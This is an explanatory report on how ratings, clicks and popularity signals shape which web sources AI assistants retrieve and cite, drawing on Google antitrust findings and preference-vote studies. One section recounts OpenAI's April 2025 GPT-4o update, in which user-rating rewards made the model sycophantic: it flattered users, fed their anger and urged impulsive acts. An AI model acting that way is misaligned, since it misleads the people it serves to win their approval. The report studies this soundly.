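# How user ratings, clicks and popularity shape which sources AI assistants rely on

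## How does an assistant choose its sources, and where do user ratings enter?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude can search the web or a private store of documents before they answer. The software passes some of what it finds to a large language model, which writes an answer with links to some of those documents. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and an assistant that uses it is a retrieval-backed assistant. AI Overviews, the answers that Google Search generates this way, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

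AI assistants and the websites they draw on collect users' reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, which links people click or ignore, and upvotes on forum posts. These reactions can change which sources assistants use in later answers, though few people who press thumbs-up intend to endorse a website.

### One question, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ashwagandha, a herbal supplement, every day.

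The assistant may not search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when established facts are enough. A question about a supplement could be handled either way. Without a search, the assistant consults no web pages, but its answer can look just as complete. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, one model searched for only half of its requests. The answers it wrote without searching had no citations but still averaged over 1,300 characters.

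If the assistant searches, it seldom uses the question as typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and can draw on saved memories about the user to do so. Google calls its version "query fan-out". A question about a weedy lawn, for example, becomes simultaneous searches on herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. The ashwagandha question might become "ashwagandha liver injury" and "ashwagandha daily dose safety", or "ashwagandha benefits", which would bring in different pages. For *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's developer interface and logged its searches. The model wrote roughly four queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words, and added a brand the user had not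 named to 28% of its queries. A page that answers the original question can be missed because it doesn't match the rewritten queries.

Retrieval comes next. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V et al., 2025), a survey of the field, gives the standard notation: for a query *q*, a retriever selects *k* documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ from a large collection, and a generator *G* produces the answer *a* = *G*(*q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ). A document outside the *k* can therefore affect the answer only if the model learned its content in training.

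Publishers can cause some of the exclusions at this step. A site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler is not eligible for ChatGPT's results. To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a text snippet. Google has also tested a switch, at first with some site owners in the UK, that removes a site from its AI answers without affecting its ordinary ranking. Developers can exclude much more. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to the search tool for programmers, describes lists of up to 100 domains to allow or block. Its sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed, the World Health Organization and three other medical sites, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. An assistant with those settings would never retrieve a Reddit thread about ashwagandha, however many upvotes the thread had.

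A ranker then orders the candidates, and their order determines which ones the model reads. Many systems rank twice, with a fast first pass over the whole collection and a slower, more careful pass over the documents the first one selects. Rathee and colleagues point out that the second pass can improve the order but cannot recover a document that the first pass missed. The ranking criteria are mostly private. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT uses "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information". Rank matters a good deal. In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search placed first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20.

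The model may receive only part of a page, even a well-ranked one. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the results the model receives, and by default it caps the total. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run a small program to filter the results before they enter the context window, the text the model can work from. If the filter drops a paragraph containing a warning about liver damage, that warning doesn't reach the model.

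Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. The model often consults more addresses than it cites, and OpenAI's developer interface can return both lists. In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own search. The text of an answer depends less on the search than the links do. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), another study of brands in AI search, cautions against attributing all such mentions to the model's memory, since some may come from sources the researchers could not observe.

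### Retrieved, cited and believed

A source can succeed in three senses, and studies that sound alike may measure different ones. The assistant retrieves a page when its search returns the page as a candidate. It cites the page when the answer links to it. It believes the page when the answer adopts the page's claims, especially when another retrieved page contradicts them. "Believes" here describes only the output, not a mental state.

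The ashwagandha search might turn up a health agency's warning and a forum thread full of satisfied users. The assistant could retrieve and link to both, then tell the user that daily use is fine. A study that counts citations would credit the two sources equally, even though the answer followed the forum.

Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, try to measure something closer to belief. They score each cited page from 0 to 1 on how much the answer seems to owe to it:

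- how often the answer refers to the page (weight 0.20)
- how early it does so (0.15)
- what share of the answer's paragraphs refer to the page (0.20)
- how similar the vocabulary is (0.25)
- how many two- and three-word phrases the page and the answer share (0.20)

Across 602 prompts, Perplexity cited about 16 sources per prompt and ChatGPT about 7, but the average page cited by ChatGPT scored 0.27, against 0.06 for Perplexity. Perplexity therefore appears to rely more on its sources when judged by the number of citations, while ChatGPT does when judged by the average page score.

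The score measures how closely an answer resembles a page, so it is a weak measure of whether the model relied on the page's claims. An answer that quotes a page at length to reject it would score high. So would an answer the model would have written anyway from what it learned in training. Conflicting sources make a better test, since the answer has to favor one of them or note the disagreement.

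None of the three senses has much to do with whether the source is accurate. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, note that repeated citation alone does not show that a source is trustworthy, since some of the domains that assistants cite most are open to anyone with a new account. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) records the quality of a site separately from whether it was cited. The word "authoritative" tends to blur these distinctions. For the question of how ratings shape source choice, it is useful to call a source authoritative if the system tends to retrieve it, cite it, or believe it when sources conflict, whether or not it is accurate.

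### Four routes from feedback to sources

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a judgment, such as a click or time spent on a page, even if the user didn't intend it as one. A popularity signal is a count of the attention or approval a source has received, such as a thread's upvotes, an account's followers or a page's past clicks.

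These signals affect source choice most directly through the ranker. A company can train the ranker on past feedback, so that it favours the kinds of page people chose before, or adjust the score of a particular document. Amazon Kendra, a search service for companies' own documents, does the second. According to *Submitting feedback for incremental learning*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, if employees who search for "health care benefits" keep choosing the second result, Kendra eventually moves it to first place. The boost fades if they stop. Kendra also lets users mark results as "relevant" or "not relevant", and AWS wants subject experts to do this for rare queries. AWS closed Kendra to new customers in July 2026, and its example concerns a list of search results. The same boost would probably alter an assistant's answers if the assistant reads from the top of the list, but this is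 an inference. Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, also uses records of searches and document views to tune its search, according to Google Cloud's *About user events*, which does not describe any effect on citations.

Ratings can also change the language model, which writes the queries, picks the citations and words the answer. Preference tuning trains a model further, without needing a list of good and bad websites, to produce the kinds of answers that people rated well. If raters tend to like answers built on vivid first-hand accounts, tuning could make such answers more common, which would favor forum threads in general, including threads that no rater saw. The training formula determines how much ratings affect the choice of citations and how much they affect tone or length. User data of some kind does reach deployed models. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, quotes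 a proposed US antitrust remedy that would require Google to share the user data that trains the generative models in its search products, but the quoted terms do not mention ratings.

A third possibility is that user feedback influences the model through the text it reads, which requires no training. The copy of a forum thread that reaches the model may include "2,300 upvotes" next to a post, and a shop's page may include an average rating of 4.7 stars. These numbers can influence the model this way only if they are included in the text it receives. xAI's developer guide *X Search* explains how the company's assistant, Grok, fetches and reads posts from the social network X, but not whether the posts arrive with their like counts.

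An assistant can also use a ranking that other people's feedback has already shaped. Google says its AI answers rely on its core Search ranking systems to find pages. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers, and the versions for businesses and universities may send them to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Grok's keyword search of X returns posts sorted by "Top" or "Latest", and xAI does not define "Top". If clicks or upvotes raise a page's rank on one of these services, the assistant is more likely to find that page, even if the assistant's maker never collected a rating.

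How much an outside search ranking affects an assistant's choice of sources is less clear than the companies' descriptions suggest. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries on Google and Bing and found that 97% of the pages it had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. For Gemini, which gets its results from Google Search, 93% of the cited pages were missing from Google's top 50. However, about half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50. The study used small models reached through developer interfaces, which may not behave like the consumer apps. Still, the figures are evidence against an assistant just taking its sources from Google's first page. They are compatible with a looser dependence, in which an assistant favours the same sites as the search engine but chooses different pages from them.

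A single piece of feedback can take more than one of these routes. For example, an upvote on an ashwagandha thread may move the thread up the forum's listing, and it also adds one to the vote count shown beside the post.

### Why the influence is hidden

A user who rates the ashwagandha answer gives a single rating to the whole answer. The answer may contain six claims and three links, and it may also be quick, clear and reassuring, so we can't tell from a thumbs-up which of these the user liked. The user may well have opened none of the links. Zhang and colleagues write that generative engines often satisfy users before they open any source, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. Users who haven't opened a page can't tell whether it supports the claim beside it, so their rating is weak evidence about the page. A system that learns from the rating may still change which pages it chooses.

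Google's Preferred Sources feature is one form of feedback that avoids this problem. People name the websites they want to see more prominently, so they are judging the source and know what their choice is for. Someone who gives an ordinary rating doesn't know what it is for. The company may use it weeks later, pooled with many others, or never use it, and the rater does not find out. Later users see a finished answer with a few links. They usually can't see the rewritten queries, the pages that ranked too low for the assistant to read, or the answer they would have received if earlier users had rated differently.

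Outside researchers are not much better able to tell whether ratings affect which sources an assistant cites. Platforms reveal little about how they select citations, as Liu and colleagues complain, and the citations vary even without any ratings. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. So if a forum thread appears in Tuesday's answer but not in Monday's, that isn't evidence that ratings put it there. To detect an effect of ratings, a researcher would need many repeated runs and a second copy of the system that had not learned from the feedback. For a commercial assistant, only the company can supply that copy.

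## What have companies disclosed about using ratings and clicks?

The most detailed accounts of how AI companies use feedback came from a failed product update and an antitrust trial. In May 2025 OpenAI said a new version of ChatGPT had started flattering its users partly because the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way. In *United States v. Google*, witnesses testified about how clicks train Google's search rankings and how its Gemini models find web pages.

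A link between feedback and sources counts as disclosed if the company or a court has described it, inferable if it follows from disclosed facts plus an unconfirmed step, and unknown if the relevant testimony or document doesn't settle whether it exists.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Over April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

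OpenAI used ratings in training its model updates. The company first trains a base model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

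The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

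This can happen without any change to the primary signal. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

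Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage with those of other users. The results for this update were favorable. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good too. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong call.

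The A/B test was a weak check on this particular change. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI watched early usage for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised several changes to its process:

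- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

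The list did not include removing thumbs ratings from the reward. But the post describes practice in spring 2025, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its current models.

The episode concerned agreeable answers, not sources. It shows that OpenAI has used ratings from ordinary users to train a widely used assistant, and that the company thinks those ratings helped change how the assistant answered. It isn't known whether the update also changed which pages ChatGPT searched for or cited. A more agreeable model could search for "ashwagandha benefits" when a user is plainly hoping for good news, and so find more enthusiastic pages, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover searches or citations.

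### What Google does with clicks

The evidence on clicks is more relevant to which sources are used, because it directly concerns the system that ranks them. The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and other states sued soon after. In August 2024 the court held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. Exclusive deals had made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, which gave it far more queries and clicks to learn from than its rivals had. Judge Amit Mehta took evidence from nearly 50 witnesses at a hearing on remedies in spring 2025.

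In an opinion that September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described several systems that Google builds from records of what people search for and what they do with the results. These records include which link a person clicks, how long the pointer hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the person returns to the results after opening a page.

Google's Navboost system aggregates queries and clicks on web results. A witness named Lehman called it a "memorization system" and compared it to a giant table. For the ashwagandha question, such a table could record that many people who typed a certain query clicked on a forum thread and few on the health agency's warning. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data from users worldwide, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to receive.

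Glue extends Navboost to everything else on the results page, such as images, maps and suggested questions. For each search, its data include the query's text and language, the user's location and device type, what Google displayed, and the clicks, hovers and time spent on the page.

Google uses implicit feedback to rank web pages. This is among the most reliable kinds of disclosure, because it comes from sworn testimony and a judge's findings. The court had found earlier that user data improves search quality at every stage of the process. Clicks can still mislead a ranking system, partly because people tend to click whatever is near the top.

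### From search logs to the pages Gemini reads

None of that shows that clicks affect an AI assistant. The link between the two is a different Google system called RankEmbed, a deep-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning. It can find a suitable page even if the page lacks some of the words in the query. For example, a search for "is ashwagandha hard on the liver" might find a page that uses the term "hepatic injury" but never the word "liver".

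Google's ranking model RankEmbed learns from a share of 70 days of search logs and from the scores of human raters, whom Google uses to measure the quality of its results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the logs as "click-and-query data", and the public version of its opinion omits the percentage used. RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models did and gave better results, especially on rare queries.

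Google connects RankEmbed to Gemini through FastSearch, a system for grounding, which means giving a language model outside information to base its answer on. FastSearch uses RankEmbed's signals to produce a short, ranked list of web results. It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. Google offers the technology to outside developers as part of Vertex AI, a cloud service, and uses the same service to ground its own Gemini app. These details come mainly from testimony by Reid, a Google witness.

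Of the assistants considered here, Gemini has the most direct documented path from clicks to sources. Google logs people's searches and clicks, and uses those logs, together with raters' scores, to train RankEmbed. FastSearch orders pages using RankEmbed's signals, and Gemini draws on FastSearch's results to write its answer.

The court did not need to measure how much clicks affect which pages Gemini cites, and its findings give no figure. RankEmbed is trained on both clicks and raters' scores, and the scores could correct some of the errors that clicks introduce. Removing clicks from the training data might change many of the pages Gemini cites or hardly any. The testimony about RankEmbed's training data dates from the 2023 trial, and Reid described FastSearch in 2025. Google may have changed either system since.

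The findings link FastSearch to RankEmbed rather than to Navboost. Navboost stores what people did with particular results, so a popular forum thread could benefit from its own past clicks. RankEmbed learns general patterns, so clicks on that thread would slightly change its estimate of which pages suit questions about supplements, and similar threads that nobody has opened could benefit. This contrast is an inference from how the witnesses described the two systems, but it is a reason not to treat Navboost as proof that popular pages get into Gemini's answers.

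FastSearch may also help explain why Chen and Koudas found so few of Gemini's cited pages in Google's top 50. If Gemini works from a shorter, rougher list than the one Search users see, its sources could differ from the visible results even though Google produces both lists. They did not test this explanation.

Google also gives the Gemini app parts of its Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things. Reid testified that click data plays no "particularly meaningful" role in building it.

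Clicks probably have some influence on AI Overviews, though it isn't clear through which system. Durrett, an expert witness, testified that the feature uses a language model to summarize search results. If those results come from the full ranking, Navboost's click data has probably influenced them. If Google uses FastSearch for AI Overviews as well, the click data in RankEmbed probably has too.

Clicks could also reach an assistant through the training of its language model, but there is much less evidence of this. Google does not use click-and-query data for Gemini's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. A Google witness, Collins, said the company had considered it but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost. According to Google's summary of the evidence, witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies don't pretrain on such data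 either.

Later training is harder to assess. Google's Search team trains Gemini further for AI Overviews with the help of a model called MAGIT, which it trains on "Search data". The government never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how important it was. It might include clicks or just the text of queries and results. Mehta called the evidence that Google trains Gemini models on user interactions "sparse". This was one reason he rejected the proposal quoted by Search Engine Journal to make Google share the user data that trains its generative models. He also saw no evidence that such data had made Google's AI answers better than its rivals'.

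### Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and workplace assistants

Clicks on Google can probably affect other companies' assistants. Google has several agreements to ground outside companies' products through Vertex AI. Those customers receive information from FastSearch's results but not the ranked list. Google has also agreed to provide a search connection for grounding Meta's language models. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, OpenAI also sought a grounding partnership with Google, but Google declined. OpenAI began building its own search index after quality problems with outside search providers.

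Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, depends on Bing in much the same way. A Microsoft witness, Schechter, explained that for some requests, but not all, Copilot writes a query, sends it to Bing and reads the results. Another witness, Cromwell, testified that Copilot "relies heavily on how Bing is ranking the results", and that this ranking determines the order of the citations that go into Copilot.

The evidence that Bing's ranking learns from clicks is less direct. The court compared how much user data Bing and Google receive, on the premise that more data improves a search engine. Schechter agreed that seeing queries new to Bing could help it recognize patterns. Copilot's dependence on Bing's ranking has been disclosed, but an effect of clicks on Copilot's citations is an inference.

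Perplexity, which calls its product an "answer machine", also had a witness at the hearing. Shevelenko said that Perplexity runs a search, identifies high-quality sources, retrieves snippets from them, ranks the snippets and has language models write the answer. This description does not explain what makes a source "high-quality". Perplexity could be using clicks, ratings, links from other sites or a list that staff keep by hand, so this evidence does not show what role, if any, feedback plays.

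The clearest disclosure concerns Amazon Kendra, a workplace product. According to AWS's guide, Kendra boosts documents that users click repeatedly, which is more specific than anything in the Google findings. But the guide, like Google Cloud's account of Gemini Enterprise, covers search results, not an assistant's citations.

### The order to share Google's click data

Google's click data may soon help train other companies' rankers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered in December, requires Google to give "qualified competitors" the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed. Google must provide the data at least twice and may charge no more than the extra cost of supplying it. The order lasts six years.

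Makers of AI assistants can qualify for the data if they meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that they plan to invest and compete in, or against, search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. They may then use the data to serve people through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. A rival assistant could learn from clicks people made on Google years earlier.

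Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or ranking signals, and the government conceded that Google could also keep the human raters' scores. Withholding the scores could affect which sources rival assistants choose, because Google trains RankEmbed on both clicks and raters' scores, while a rival would get only the clicks. The rival's ranker would depend more on clicks unless the company paid for its own quality judgments.

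Google objected that a competitor could use the data to train a language model to mimic its rankings. It relied on an expert witness, Allan, who said under questioning that the aim had been to see whether rivals could improve their systems, not whether they could match Google's. Mehta found the worry overstated and pointed out that the remedy was meant to make rivals better. Even so, rankers that learn from the same clicks would probably share some preferences, including any mistaken ones.

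Google's other main objection was about privacy, and Mehta took it more seriously. If someone in a small town searches for a rare illness, the query can identify that person even without a name attached. Experts for both sides agreed that privacy techniques could make sharing safe. One technique, k-anonymity, removes or blurs records until each one matches at least *k* people, but it can remove much of the data. When Google shared data under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, its privacy filters excluded 99% of queries. Such filters remove rare queries first, so the remaining data might be of little use for unusual questions, where RankEmbed helped Google most.

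The judgment also lets qualified competitors license Google's ranked web results for five years, for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that. If a company gave those results to its assistant, clicks by Google's users would influence which sources the assistant relies on, without the company having to train anything. The license covers only queries from human users, not "synthetic queries", so it may not cover queries that an assistant has rewritten. The government had also asked for FastSearch's results, but Google does not have to license those.

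None of this is certain to survive the appeals. In January 2026, Google asked the court to suspend the data-sharing and licensing duties while it appealed (MLex, *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit*, 2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). Google has also complained that the government's proposed measures go beyond what the order requires (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

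Both sides have appealed. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In early October 2026, Google was still trying to overturn the original verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The EU has gone further, with binding rules that require Google to share anonymized search data not only with eligible rival search engines but also with AI chatbots that can search (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google has appealed there too, arguing that the requirement would expose people's private searches without sufficient anonymization (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

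The table grades the evidence for each product.

| Product | Feedback signal | What it affects | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o update, April 2025) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The model's training and the decision to launch it | Disclosed for answers; effect on sources unknown |
| Google Search | Clicks, hovers and quick returns | Order of web results | Disclosed |
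| Gemini app | Clicks, along with human raters' scores | Ranking of the pages that ground its answers | Disclosed; size of the effect unknown |
| AI Overviews | Clicks, through search ranking | Pages the model summarizes | Inferable |
| AI Overviews | "Search data" of an unspecified kind | Training of the model that writes the answers | Use disclosed; role of clicks unknown |
| Microsoft Copilot | Clicks, through Bing's ranking | Order of citations | Reliance on Bing disclosed; role of clicks inferable |
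| Perplexity | Not specified in testimony | Choice and ranking of sources | Unknown |
| Amazon Kendra | Clicks and relevance marks | Position of particular documents | Disclosed for search; effect on AI answers inferable |
| Gemini Enterprise | Searches and document views | Tuning of workplace search | Disclosed for search; effect on citations unknown |

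## What do people reward when they rate an answer with citations?

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but those ratings are private, so outsiders can't check what kinds of sources users favored. The best public substitute is data from websites where people ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one. On these sites, the general public tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages had little to do with the text. Researchers who judged answers about science were less easily swayed by citations.

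### How a vote becomes a coefficient

Most analyses of such votes use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model a strength score *s* and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

If the scores are equal, *d* is 0 and each side has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. A computer finds the scores by searching for the set that best fits the recorded votes.

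People may also vote for things other than a model's general ability, such as length or neat formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, handle this by adding a term for each feature:

d = s(A) − s(B) + γz

Here *z* is A's advantage on the feature, and the coefficient γ is how much that advantage counts when the models' strengths are held constant. To get *z*, they first divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. If A has nine citations and B has three, that gives (9 − 3) / (9 + 3) = 0.5. They then rescale the result so that different features can be compared. One unit of *z* is typically one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers usually differ.

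A coefficient of 0.2 turns an even match into a 55% chance of winning, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) is about 0.55. Dividing the coefficient by four gives the approximate gain in an even match. The gain is smaller when one side is already the favorite, so a model with an 80% chance would rise only to about 83%.

These coefficients describe what correlates with winning, which may not be what causes it. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be better in ways the calculation doesn't capture.

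### Votes from the general public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) released the first large public set of votes on answers from models that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, a website of the same name collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. The users came from 136 countries and did not need to log in. Only 19% of their prompts asked for a specific fact, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a task.

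Voters preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one more unit of citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The effect was largest for questions that called for analysis and wasn't statistically significant for practical guidance, such as fixing a bug.

People seem to prefer answers with more citations even after accounting for length, which matters because longer answers have room for more citations. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena, which runs the website, included length, citation count and the types of site cited in one calculation. Length and citation count both remained significant.

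Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether voters cared if the citations supported the claims. They sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and were able to collect the cited pages for 780 of them. A language model split each answer into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Voters tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), and their preference for answers with more irrelevant citations was nearly as strong (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

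So an answer about ashwagandha would gain about as much from a link to a general page on herbal tea as from a link to a study of liver injury. The irrelevant citations were often harder to spot than that, though, because the page was on a related topic or the claim differed slightly from what the page said. A voter would have had to read the page to notice. Answers that make many claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for detailed answers.

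The type of site cited mattered less. Citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow had a coefficient of 0.073, community sites such as Reddit and Substack 0.061, social media 0.057, and Wikipedia −0.071. Each of these shifts the chance of winning an even match by less than two percentage points. Miroyan and colleagues read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and concluded that they probably lost because the articles were often too broad for the question and poorly suited to questions about recent events. In one example, a voter with a question about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section.

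Arena's earlier analysis found that no type of site had a significant effect after controlling for length and citation count, so the votes don't show that people trust Reddit more than Wikipedia. The categories are also rough, because Miroyan and colleagues sorted sites by web address. They put Microsoft's own pages with Stack Overflow as technology sites, and wikiHow with Wikipedia. The votes also don't show that people trusted YouTube, Reddit, Substack or tech blogs, although Arena, then called LMArena, listed them under the heading "Specific, Trusted Sources".

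The analysis is correlational. Each model did its own searching, so an answer with many citations may have won because a better search produced better content. A smaller test suggests that content matters for some questions. On Arena's general chat site, the team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search for factual questions.

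Miroyan and colleagues also checked that people weren't voting at random. Three experts judged a sample of 100 pairs and, leaving out ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is reasonable, since only the person who asked knows exactly what they wanted, but it makes a single vote a noisy measure of what an expert would prefer.

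### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar website for questions about scientific literature. It collected 20,832 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. When a second expert judged a sample of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

These researchers did distinguish supporting citations, which had a coefficient of 0.155, from irrelevant or contradicting ones, which had a coefficient of −0.154.

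| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visited the site | Mostly researchers, many of them trained for the task |
| Questions | Any topic | Scientific literature |
| Documents | Each model searched the web | Both models received the same passages from papers |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

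Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes again and separated two things that a simple count combines. One is the total number of citations, including repeats. The other is their diversity, which they measure with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. Suppose an answer has eight citations. If it cites four papers twice each, its diversity is 2. If it cites one paper five times and three others once each, its diversity falls to about 1.55, even though it still has eight citations to four papers.

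Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 3.5), and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points (1.8 to 5.3). The evidence for the diversity effect is weaker, because its interval barely excludes zero. The age of the cited papers made no significant difference.

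Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset in which 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise compared answers from two models. Across 169 comparisons, diversity added 11.7 points, while a higher number of citations subtracted 6.5. The annotators also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list. Unlike the SciArena voters, they strongly preferred longer answers.

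### Why the two groups disagree

The analyses disagree partly because they count different things. When source diversity is held constant, extra citations are mostly repeats of sources the answer has already used, which readers may find distracting. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate repeats from new sources, so their coefficient includes any preference voters had for a wider range of websites.

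This can't be the full explanation, because Zhao and colleagues didn't separate them either, and their coefficient for the number of citations was still less than a fifth of Search Arena's.

Differences in how the models found documents probably matter too. A Search Arena model that searched well could have more to cite and more to say, so answers with more citations could win more votes even if voters ignored the citations. SciArena gave both models the same passages, so neither could gain this advantage.

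The remaining possible explanation is that the voters and their questions differ. Researchers are better equipped to notice when a paper doesn't support a claim, and they may need the citation for their own work, so they have more reason to check it than someone choosing a laptop. Zhao and colleagues also asked four researchers to compare SciArena with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The researchers complained that the commercial assistants sometimes cited blogs and media articles, which they trusted less. Four people are too few to establish a general difference, but their view contrasts with the small advantage that blogs and forums had among Search Arena's voters.

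The public and researchers didn't judge the same answers in any of these studies, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from differences in the questions or the search.

### When a language model does the judging

Human votes are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose between two answers instead. Hou and colleagues tested four of these LLM judges on the same pairs that people had judged. The judges received the answers but could not open the sources.

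On the SciArena pairs, all four models favored diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 for people. Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two others showed no significant preference about the number of citations. Three of the four strongly favored longer answers, but the human voters did not. On ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalized the mismatched reference lists that people had disliked.

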